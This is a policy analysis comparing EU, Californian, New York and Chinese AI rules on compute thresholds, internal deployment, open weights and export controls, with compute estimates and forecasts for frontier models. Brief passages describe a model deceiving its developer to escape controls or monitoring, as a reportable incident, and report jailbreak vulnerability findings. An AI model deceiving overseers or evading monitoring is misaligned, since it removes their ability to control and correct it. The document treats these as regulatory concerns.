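The wording of Article 2 does not cover a Chinese company that serves only users outside the mainland, even if all its engineers and chips are in Beijing. A website that accepts users from anywhere is harder to classify. Zhong Lun found the draft unclear on whether a service had to be aimed at the mainland public or just open to them, and the final wording does not settle the point. A company that blocks mainland registrations has a much stronger case that it falls outside Article 2 than one that only refrains from advertising there.

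Export controls may soon apply to this arrangement. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of them are AI technologies.

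The proposal would restrict exports of core technology, such as weights and source code, for large models. The Straits Times describes these as models trained on "important data" with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Its article does not make clear whether a top-ten model must also have been trained on important data, which broadly means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

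Deploying such a model overseas would count as an export, though a company using its own infrastructure there might qualify for an automatic licence. The licensing rules were still in draft, but ChinaTalk reports that a registration duty took effect immediately. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner.

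A developer that licenses a large enough model to an American cloud company could therefore avoid the Interim Measures and still have to register the deal. The ministry's stated aims include preventing attacks on critical infrastructure and keeping AI under human control, which are closer to catastrophic risk than anything in the 31 categories. But the duty to register depends on a transfer abroad, so the same model could run inside the Beijing laboratory without triggering it.

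### Services from abroad

Under Article 20, if a service provided from outside the mainland does not comply with Chinese law or the Measures, the CAC notifies other authorities, which can take "technical measures and other necessary measures". Duan et al. and PwC understand this to include blocking.

Inside Privacy adds that Article 20 does not give regulators the power to audit a foreign provider, and that the Measures do not expressly forbid people or companies in China from using foreign services. The San Francisco company from the earlier examples would risk losing access to Chinese customers if it opened its chatbot to them without complying, but a company that does not want the Chinese market can ignore that risk.

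Duan and colleagues conclude that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own public product must comply as the provider, and that the authorities can punish it under Article 21. The practical risk therefore falls mostly on the local company, whose staff and assets regulators can reach.

### Downloadable weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let others run a model on their own computers. A developer that only publishes weights does not generate content for anyone, so on the most natural reading of the rules it provides no generative AI service. Anyone who downloads the weights and uses them to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China becomes the provider.

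The April draft would have given a regulator a stronger argument against a developer that publishes model weights. It covered those who provided interfaces "and other means which support others to themselves generate" content, which fairly describes publishing weights. The final definition drops the words about supporting others and keeps "other means" only as a way of providing a service. A regulator could still read it broadly enough to cover a download, and the Measures do not settle whether that reading is correct.

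The 2025 standard has rules for models that run on a user's own device, but they depend on a continuing relationship between provider and user. The user must activate the service through official channels, and the provider must filter the model's output and push security updates. A file of weights has no activation step, and anyone who downloads it can remove the filter.

A developer still has two practical reasons to follow the rules. If it also runs a public chatbot, as DeepSeek does, the duties apply to that chatbot however the developer distributes the weights. And if it wants Chinese companies to build public products on its model, filing the model makes it easier for them to argue that it comes from a lawful source.

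The Straits Times reports that the export proposal would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain and would offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other exports involving open-source AI. New weights are not in the public domain when a developer first uploads them, so the first release of a very large model might need such a licence.

### Rules that reach development before release

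The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most prominent law that refers to AI research itself. According to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), it supports basic research, improves ethics rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. As described there, these are policies for the state to pursue and do not give developers a specific duty that begins at a certain stage of training, so they do not close the gap for a model kept in-house.

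Under trial measures on ethics review from China's Ministry of Science and Technology and other agencies, in force since December 2023, an organisation working on AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must also review the committee's opinion for a short list of projects, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, and of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

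A model might therefore meet a test much like Article 17's before anyone outside the laboratory has used it. But the review concerns the ethics of a research project, and the rules do not prescribe a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A laboratory could also argue that a model it will never release cannot mobilise anyone.

China's standards committee has published guidelines on AI ethics that refer to control more directly. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists nine principles, including that control remains with humans, and includes human control among the minimum requirements. Such guidelines set out what the authorities expect of developers but, unlike Article 17, do not require them to file anything.

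On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced work on safety standards and ethics guidance for the whole life of an AI system, from development to operation. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, they are meant to prevent risks including loss of control. Wang said that developers would have to manage risks more strictly and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and he promised transition periods and trial schemes for particular industries. If the standards become binding, a Chinese developer could have duties while a model is still in training, but Wang announced no figure or event that would make them apply.

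### The scholars' draft of 2024

A group of Chinese legal scholars had already proposed such a trigger in March 2024, in a draft of a general AI law. The draft would have created a class of "critical AI" with heavier duties. A foundation model could fall into this class by reaching a certain level of compute, parameters or scale of use, but the draft did not set those levels.

Duties based on compute and parameters could cover the Beijing laboratory's in-house model, which the Interim Measures leave out. Duties based on scale of use could cover a small distilled model with 100 million users, but would not address risks during development.

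Academics wrote the draft, and it has no legal force. The 2026 export proposal includes a parameter count and rankings, which shows that the government is willing to use measures of size, performance and usage, though so far only to control exports.

A general AI law has been on the government's agenda since 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plan. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that Vice Minister of Justice Wu Zeng named comprehensive AI legislation as a priority for 2026. In its plan for the year, the State Council also promises to speed up this legislation. But none of the 14 bills that the plan schedules for submission to the legislature is an AI law, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026).

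## Models used inside a company or released to a few customers

A Beijing laboratory has no duties under China's Interim Measures for a model it keeps in-house, because it doesn't offer that model to the public. In the EU, California and New York, a developer's duties depend first on compute, but some begin only when someone outside the company gets the model, and others require a connection to the EU or to New York.

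A company can have a model for months before anyone outside gets it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, since updated), a legal commentary, says OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. It also cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which put the best internal models about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

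In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that internal use can also be riskier than public release. Staff often work with versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper trace release-based triggers to product law, which is based on the assumption that danger begins when a product reaches its buyers. In the United States, nuclear and drug regulators step in earlier. Nuclear regulators place inspectors inside plants, and drug regulators review trial protocols before testing begins. Critics think release is too late a trigger because several security incidents in 2026 involved models that were being tested.

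### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on a "provider", meaning someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission says this includes offering access through an API or cloud service, providing a download, or installing a copy on a customer's own machines.

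The definition sets no minimum number of customers. If a developer gives one bank in Lyon private access to a model in March and opens the model to everyone in September, the developer has been a provider since March. The September release does not count as a second placing on the market, but if the model is a systemic-risk model, the developer must keep assessing its risks as its use grows.

A developer can also become a provider without dealing with anyone in Europe. Suppose a Californian laboratory licenses its model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into a product and sells that in Germany. The Commission considers the model placed on the Union market when the product goes on sale there, and it treats the laboratory as the provider. If the laboratory has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the Union, the Canadian firm becomes the provider instead. A contract clause can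 therefore move the duties to a company that did not train the model and may know much less about its dangers.

The Commission's view that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run also affects when duties apply. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties for model providers should apply once the model is on the market. But a developer planning to sell a systemic-risk model in Europe must assess risks during development, and must give notice before training ends if it can foresee passing 10^25 FLOP.

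A developer that does not intend to place its model on the Union market can argue that it is therefore not a provider. If it later decides to do so, it will have to account for the model's whole life cycle, and may struggle to produce a convincing risk assessment for a training run it did not assess at the time.

### A provider's own use of its model in Europe

Recital 97 also deals with a company that uses its own model without supplying it to anyone. The model duties do not apply if the use is purely internal, is not "essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders, and does not affect people's rights. Drawing on this exemption, the European Commission includes internal use among its examples of placing a model on the market if that use is essential to what the company provides to outsiders or affects people's rights in the Union.

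This step is open to challenge because an exemption for some internal uses does not prove that all other internal uses place a model on the market. Under the Act, placing a model on the market still requires supplying it for distribution or use on the Union market, and a company that runs its own model does not obviously supply it to anyone. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

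Pistillo suggests that using a model inside a company might count as "placing on the market" under the EU AI Act. "Supply" can mean making something available, and the EU regulation on products linked to deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. But he concedes that this reading stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market". It would also remove most of the difference between that phrase and "putting into service", which the Act uses for AI systems but not for models.

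Suppose a company sells a small chatbot in Europe and keeps a much larger model in San Francisco. If the larger model checks every answer before European customers see it, the service cannot run as designed without that model. On the Commission's view, the larger model is probably on the Union market from the day it starts checking those answers. The company can still object that customers receive only a service that depends on the model, not the model itself.

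The result is less certain if the larger model only helped to build the chatbot, for instance by writing code and training data. On a narrow reading, this work was not essential for "providing" the service, because the chatbot now runs without the larger model, but on a broad reading it was, because the company could not have made the chatbot without it. The guidelines give no example that settles this. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it would leave out one of the uses that most concern Kwon and Casper, which is using a powerful internal model to help create the next generation of public models.

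### Internal tools and the research exemptions

Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive, based on the difference between a model and an AI system. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds components such as an interface, tools and permission to act. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system places the model on the market when it makes the system available or puts it into service. The Act defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union".

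Suppose the San Francisco company turns its larger model into a coding assistant and gives it to engineers in Dublin. On the day those engineers first use it, the company has arguably put a system into service in the Union, and so placed the model on the market. This argument is stronger than the one about essential processes because the definition of putting into service mentions a company's own use. Kwon and Casper also conclude that an internal model can fall under the Act if it is integrated into a system.

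The company could avoid this route by giving the assistant only to staff in California. Pistillo notes that the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union, so sending the assistant's research results to Dublin might bring the system within the law. It is less clear that this would place the underlying model on the Union market, a condition for the provider's duties for general-purpose models to apply. Withholding the assistant from European staff while continuing to use it elsewhere as before would fit the definition of regulatory arbitrage.

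Article 2(8), one of two research exemptions that complicate the argument, covers research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. This helps a company that is still training and testing, but on Pistillo's interpretation the exemption ends when staff begin to use the model for their ordinary work, even if no outsider has access.

Article 2(6) can still apply after that point, but only to models or systems that a company has "specifically developed" and put into use solely for scientific research and development. The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product-oriented research can take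 place in a pilot plant or at full production scale.

By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would probably qualify as scientific, but a model that makes chips run more efficiently for the next commercial product probably would not. Pistillo acknowledges that scale is an unreliable guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific. Purpose can be unclear too, because a general discovery about training may end up in a product years later.

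### Deployment and internal use in California

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. Some of its duties apply even if the model never leaves the company, while others depend on deployment. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines "deploy" as giving a third party a frontier model to use, change, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

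| Duty | What starts it | Covers a model that never leaves the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | No |
| Safety framework that covers risk from internal use (large developers only) | Becoming a large frontier developer | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, sent to the state (large developers only) | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes |
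| Critical safety incident reports | Discovering an incident involving a frontier model | Yes |

The company must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

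Kwon and Casper criticise the act for not defining "extensively". A company could decide that 200 engineers using a model every day is not extensive use and skip the review. But the word appears only in the item that requires this review. The more general item on managing internal risk has no such limit, so the framework should cover even modest internal use.

Companies send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, the regulator must approve any other schedule. Kwon and Casper note that the states receive the summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. An internal model also has no customers or outside researchers who might notice a problem. California's whistleblower protections therefore matter more for internal models than for public ones, and Kwon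 and Casper find no equivalent protections in New York's act.

A critical safety incident can occur without anyone being hurt if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If a model unexpectedly deceives engineers during an unrelated test, the company may have to report it even if no outsider has ever used the model.

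The two states' definitions leave a gap during training, because a company can be a frontier developer before its model "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model deceives its developer after 6 × 10^25 operations, the company can argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model. A regulator would probably answer that the definitions should be read together.

### "Developed, deployed, or operating" in New York

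New York's amended RAISE Act similarly distinguishes deployment from internal use, but according to the New York State Senate, it applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". Because this limit concerns the model, the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the law applies.

The three words cover different facts:

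- "Developed" would cover a model that engineers in Manhattan helped to train, even if all the chips were in Texas. The words "in part" make it hard to dismiss a small local team.
- "Deployed" brings in the act's definition of making a model available to a third party, most naturally a customer in New York.
- "Operating" has no definition. It clearly covers a model running on servers in the state, and may also cover one that runs in Virginia while an employee in New York uses it.

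New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models that are "developed," "deployed" or "operating" in the state, and only "deployed" requires someone outside the company to have access. The act therefore covers a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own Manhattan office, as long as the model passes the compute test. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the act as applying to developers that make their models available in New York, which would leave out that model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, keeps all three words.

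The disclosure rule uses the same verbs, but for the developer's own actions. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. Suppose a laboratory licenses its model to a Texas company, whose New York branch runs a copy. The act applies to the model because it is operating in New York, but the laboratory can argue that it has done nothing there that requires a disclosure.

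The word "develop" also means that a large frontier developer training a frontier model in New York should have its statement on file before training starts, months before any customer sees the model. The rule expressly covers development, and it would be defeated if a developer could argue that it is not developing a frontier model until the training run passes 10^26 operations. Kwon and Casper think such filings help the state identify covered companies, though the filings do not reveal which internal systems a company has.

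Unlike New York's act, California's contains no territorial limit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's limit could help protect its act under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state laws that burden trade between states. But the limit also lets a company escape the act, however much compute it uses, by keeping its people, servers and customers out of New York.

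### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. Whether the three laws cover it depends partly on its training compute. We assume that training took more than 10^26 operations, which seems likely for a leading model of that year.

California's act was already in force, and Anthropic was a large frontier developer throughout 2026. Anthropic's framework had to cover the risks of using the model internally, even before any partner had access, from 1 January 2026 or the start of internal use, whichever was later.

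The transparency report was due by the time the first partner could use the model, because giving even one third party access counts as deployment. The exception for evaluation depends on the main purpose of the access, not on whether the release is called a "preview". It would cover a firm that Anthropic invited mainly to test the model, but not a partner that used the model mainly to find weaknesses in its own software, even if that partner also sent Anthropic comments.

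Pistillo cites the system card Anthropic published, a report on the model's abilities and risks. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in such a document. The public can therefore learn about a model it cannot use, although the developer may remove details to protect security or trade secrets. If Anthropic later offered the same version to everyone, it would not need a new report, because the duty applies to new or substantially modified models.

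In the EU, the model was on the market from the day Anthropic first gave a partner access for use there, even if the partner paid nothing. Its compute would have put it in the systemic-risk class, so Anthropic would have had to meet the full set of duties from that day and notify the Commission earlier. If all the partners were outside Europe, whether the model was on the EU market would depend on whether they built it into products for the European market and whether Anthropic had excluded that use.

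If a partner used Mythos Preview in the United States to repair its software and then sold that software in Europe, that alone would probably not place the model on the Union market, because the model would not be built into the software. Anthropic's own use could still place it on the market if the model was essential to a service that European customers received, or if staff in the Union used it as part of an internal system.

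New York's act did not apply to the release, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If the model is still operating in New York on that date, Anthropic will need a disclosure statement and a framework that covers the model. The transparency report is due before or at deployment, so the act probably does not require one for a 2026 release. A substantially modified version deployed after 1 January 2027 would need a report.

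### A model kept for internal research

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in revenue in 2026. In March 2027 it starts training a model in California, and by June the training has used 3 × 10^26 operations. From July its researchers use the model to plan experiments and write training code for the company's next commercial product, but no one outside the company ever has access to the model.

California's act covers the company from March at the latest. The company's framework must apply to the new model, and from July the company must manage the risks of internal use and regularly send summaries of its assessments to the state. It never has to publish a transparency report for this model, so the public may not learn that the model exists. If the company's revenue were below $500 million, it would not need the framework or the summaries either.

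New York's act applies to the company from March if part of its training team works in the state, and the disclosure statement is due before training starts. If the company has no people or servers in the state, the act does not apply. If it opened a Manhattan office in September and let the staff there use the model, it would have to assume the model was now "operating" partly in New York. The act exempts accredited universities in the state for academic research on AI models, but not companies doing the same research.

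In Europe, the company's duties for the model could start in July, later or never. If engineers in Dublin use the model through an internal coding assistant from July, it would count as placed on the market then, under Pistillo's argument. If only staff in California use it, the company has a good case that the Act does not cover the model, even when a product the model helped to build goes on sale in Europe. The new product would have its own duties, but the company would not have to test the internal model for the EU.

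Calling the work "research" would not by itself exempt the model once the company uses it in Dublin, because the work is meant to improve a commercial product. The company would have a much better claim to the scientific exemption if it had built the model only to study how such systems fail. A general model that it later assigned to that study would not be "specifically developed" for it, as the exemption requires.

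## How much room the triggers leave for different developers

A company that uses a frontier model only inside its California offices has duties in that state and perhaps none in Europe, while a company that sells a smaller model in Europe can have duties there and none in California. The table combines the triggers as they will apply in 2027, when New York's amended act is in force. The column headings give the kind of offer or connection each law requires, and the rows give compute and revenue.

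| Compute and revenue | EU: model on the Union market | California: no territorial limit | New York: model developed, deployed or operating there | China: public-facing service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 FLOP, any revenue | From about 10^23 FLOP, duties on documentation, copyright and training content; systemic-risk duties mainly after designation | None | None | Duties on content, data and users; assessment and filing if the service can influence public opinion |
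| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, any revenue | Systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no such risk | None | None | Same |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, revenue up to $500 million | Same as the row above | Incident reports and whistleblower protection; basic transparency report if outsiders get the model | Incident reports; basic transparency report if outsiders get the model | Same |
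| Above 10^26 FLOP, revenue above $500 million | Same as the row above | All of that, plus a safety framework, risk summaries at release and summaries on internal use | As in California but without whistleblower protection, plus an ownership disclosure and a share of the regulator's costs | Same |

China's entries are the same in every row because duties there don't depend on compute or revenue. In California and New York, revenue matters only above 10^26 operations, so a company with $50 billion in sales and a model just under that threshold has no more duties than a start-up. Illinois uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and adds an annual audit for developers above it from 2028.

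The laws differ most for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, where the EU imposes its full set of duties and the two states impose none. If a company keeps such a model off the EU market and offers no public service in mainland China, none of the four laws requires it to assess the model's dangers.

### Six developers in 2027

A company with $40 billion in revenue might sell a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in Paris, New York and Los Angeles. In Europe it must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. California and New York require nothing for this model, because its training compute is only a fifth of their threshold. That would remain true if the company had also trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The larger model would make it a large frontier developer, but it would still not have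 to publish a transparency report for the smaller one.

A second company is just as rich, but the model it sells in those three cities took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so all three laws apply to it in full. China's Interim Measures do not apply, because the company offers no public service on the mainland. This company has the least room of the six. It could keep the model out of Europe and, with some effort, out of New York, but California's act has no territorial limit, and the company is far above both of the state's thresholds.

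A laboratory with the same 3 × 10^26 model and no sales has far fewer duties in the United States. It must report critical safety incidents and publish the basic transparency report when it first gives outsiders the model, and in California it may not punish whistleblowers. It needs no safety framework or risk summaries, and neither state's penalty clause covers a developer below the revenue threshold. The EU ignores revenue, so every systemic-risk duty would apply once the laboratory put the model on the European market, even by giving one customer a free trial.

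Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights under an open licence. In Europe, it needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If it used 6% more compute, all the systemic-risk duties would apply, and the open licence would no longer exempt it from the documentation duties. The Commission could also designate the model as a systemic risk on grounds such as its number of users, a factor in the Act that the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights. California and New York require nothing. In China, publishing weights probably creates no duty, but if the developer also runs a public chatbot, the Interim Measures apply, and it probably has to complete the security assessment and filing.

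The developer with the most room is a Chinese supplier that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it privately and only to mainland banks and manufacturers, whose own staff are the only users. The supplier probably has no public-facing service, it has put nothing on the EU market, and its model is below the American threshold, so it most likely has no duties under any of the four laws.

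The supplier's customers could change that. If one of the banks put the model into a public app, the supplier would have duties under the broader reading of the Interim Measures. If a manufacturer sold a product containing the model in Germany, the supplier would have a systemic-risk model on the EU market unless it had clearly excluded that use.

A company that keeps its model in-house has nearly as much room. If it has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP that only its San Francisco staff use, it has no duties for that model under any of the four laws. At 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, California would require a framework, incident reports and regular summaries of internal risk assessments, but not a public transparency report. The other three laws would not apply while the model had no connection with Europe, New York or the Chinese public. Compute makes the difference because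 only California's law covers a purely internal model without some further connection.

### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest date from around mid-2025. Epoch gives a figure for 25 of them, and 23 of those are below 10^26. The models below 10^26 include OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, both at 2.1 × 10^25, ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25. The other two are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch labels speculative.

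In mid-2025, the rich company with a 2 × 10^25 model was typical. Almost every large model with a compute estimate was above the EU's threshold and below the one California was about to adopt.

The other eight models have no figure. For OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Epoch infers that training probably passed 10^25, based on the performance of earlier models and the chips each company owned. Some of the eight may also have passed 10^26.

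Compute figures near the EU's threshold are much less certain than they look. Epoch calculates compute directly when a developer has published enough details. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, which are its results on standard tests. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error that would have put the model in the systemic-risk class. It gave DeepSeek-V2 more than four times its true compute. The method overestimates compute for models that get unusually good results from little training.

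Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. One is Inflection-2.5, whose developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute. That comes to 8.4 × 10^24 using Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, but Epoch lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperforms a predecessor that used that much. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out. Outsiders can therefore tell which models are close to the threshold, but often not whether they are above or below it.

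Estimates around 10^26 are just as imprecise. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that outside analysts put only a few models above California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Of the OpenAI models that might qualify, Epoch has a figure only for GPT-4.5, which it puts at 6.4 × 10^25 with low precision. If that figure is right, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 56% more compute to cross the threshold.

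Epoch's list is also not a count of the models the EU regulates, because it includes Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training, and models whose developers may never have offered them in Europe.

### Chinese open-weight models of 2026

Chinese developers often publish the two numbers that the 6 × N × D formula needs. DeepSeek-AI's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its larger model, V4 Pro, 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

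6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3% below the EU's threshold. The table adds the smaller V4 Flash and two models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the company's Kimi Team, gives the active parameter and token counts for the older model. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 104 billion active parameters for the newer one. There is no firm token count for K3, so the table uses two assumed counts.

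| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K3, with as many tokens as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K3, with as many tokens as V4 Pro | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

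Rounding alone cannot bring V4 Pro to 10^25 FLOP. If the true values were 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the result would be 9.95 × 10^24. But the formula covers only pre-training, and it leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. The EU also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. V4 Pro needed only another 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning on some 760 billion tokens would have been enough, assuming about eight operations per active parameter to generate each token and learn from it.

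DeepSeek's later training makes V4 Pro's training compute harder to count. The company first trained separate expert versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. The Commission excludes a teacher's training compute from a distilled student's total, but counts the compute a provider later uses on the same model. The experts' training therefore probably counts if they are stages in V4 Pro's development, but not if they are teachers. The finished model could easily be above 10^25 either way.

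A great deal depends on this for DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that the company published V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, so below the line the model should qualify for the open-source exemption. Above the line, DeepSeek would have every systemic-risk duty. (A total just below a threshold does not reveal why a developer stopped there.)

Kimi K3 would cross 10^25 at about 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. K3 has more than three times K2's active parameters, and developers normally train larger models on more data, so K3 is probably in the systemic-risk class. To reach 10^26 in pre-training, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4 Pro, which seems unlikely. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI offered the model through public apps and an API, with downloadable weights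 to follow. If this analysis is right, Moonshot has full duties for K3 in Europe, provided the model is on the market there, content duties in China, and none in California or New York.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cannot be placed in a band without both its active parameter count and its number of training tokens. The Decoder gives 754 billion parameters for an earlier version, GLM-5.1, but that is the total, and the formula needs the active parameters. Using V4 Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead of its 49 billion active ones would give 3.2 × 10^26, wrongly placing it above the American threshold.

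### How far open models trail the frontier

DeepSeek estimates that V4 Pro is about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. A model just below 10^25 FLOP would matter less for safety if that gap were years. At its highest effort setting, V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap depends on the task. V4 Pro still trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro in knowledge tests, and it approached Claude Opus 4.5 in DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

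The developer reported these figures for its own model, and they measure usefulness more than danger. The highest effort setting also uses extra computation for each answer, which no law counts toward the training total. Even so, training V4 Pro took about one forty-seventh of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok-3, a model from February 2025.

Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an online commentary by genaiassembling, K3 topped the WebDev Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, the first time an open model had beaten every closed one on a blind coding test. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, it was four points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But K3 probably used more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so it is weaker evidence of what a developer can do below that threshold.

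An open model that activates only 23 billion parameters provides better evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a separate report from *Kimi K2*, calls this model 375B-A23B. To pass 10^25 FLOP in pre-training, it would have needed about 72 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V4 Pro. *K2-Horizon* reports that the model outscored both of the GPT-5.6 versions it was compared with on a test of banking tasks, and one of them on a test of tool use. It was much weaker than the closed models on expert-level science.

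That pattern makes it harder to describe the lag with a single figure. A model below the EU's threshold might be months behind at running software and further behind at advanced scientific problems. The lag in running software could matter most for the risk of cyberattacks, and the lag in science for the risk of biological weapons.

An open model can also be easier to misuse than a stronger closed one. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests covered DeepSeek's 2025 models, which all fall below California's threshold. V4 Pro almost certainly does too.

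American businesses already use models trained with this little compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding start-up, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent and that DoorDash gives some lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. Training the original K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so later versions are also below the EU's line unless further training more than tripled that total.

### A forecast to 2028

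Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. They first estimated how fast the world's total AI compute was growing. One earlier analysis put this growth at 3.4 times a year, while training compute in Epoch's database had grown 6.3 times a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight and arrived at about 4.1 times a year.

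They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times larger received roughly eight to thirteen times as much compute in total. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute.

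The other important assumption was the largest model's share of each year's training compute, which they varied between about 5% and 50%. A small share means several companies can train models of similar size, so more models exceed a given threshold. The table gives the middle result of 1,000 runs for the end of each year, with the range that contained 90% of the results.

| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
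|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their ranges. This gives the method only limited support, because they had taken its main assumptions from the same years. For 2024 they predicted 23, and Epoch had recorded 24, though they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

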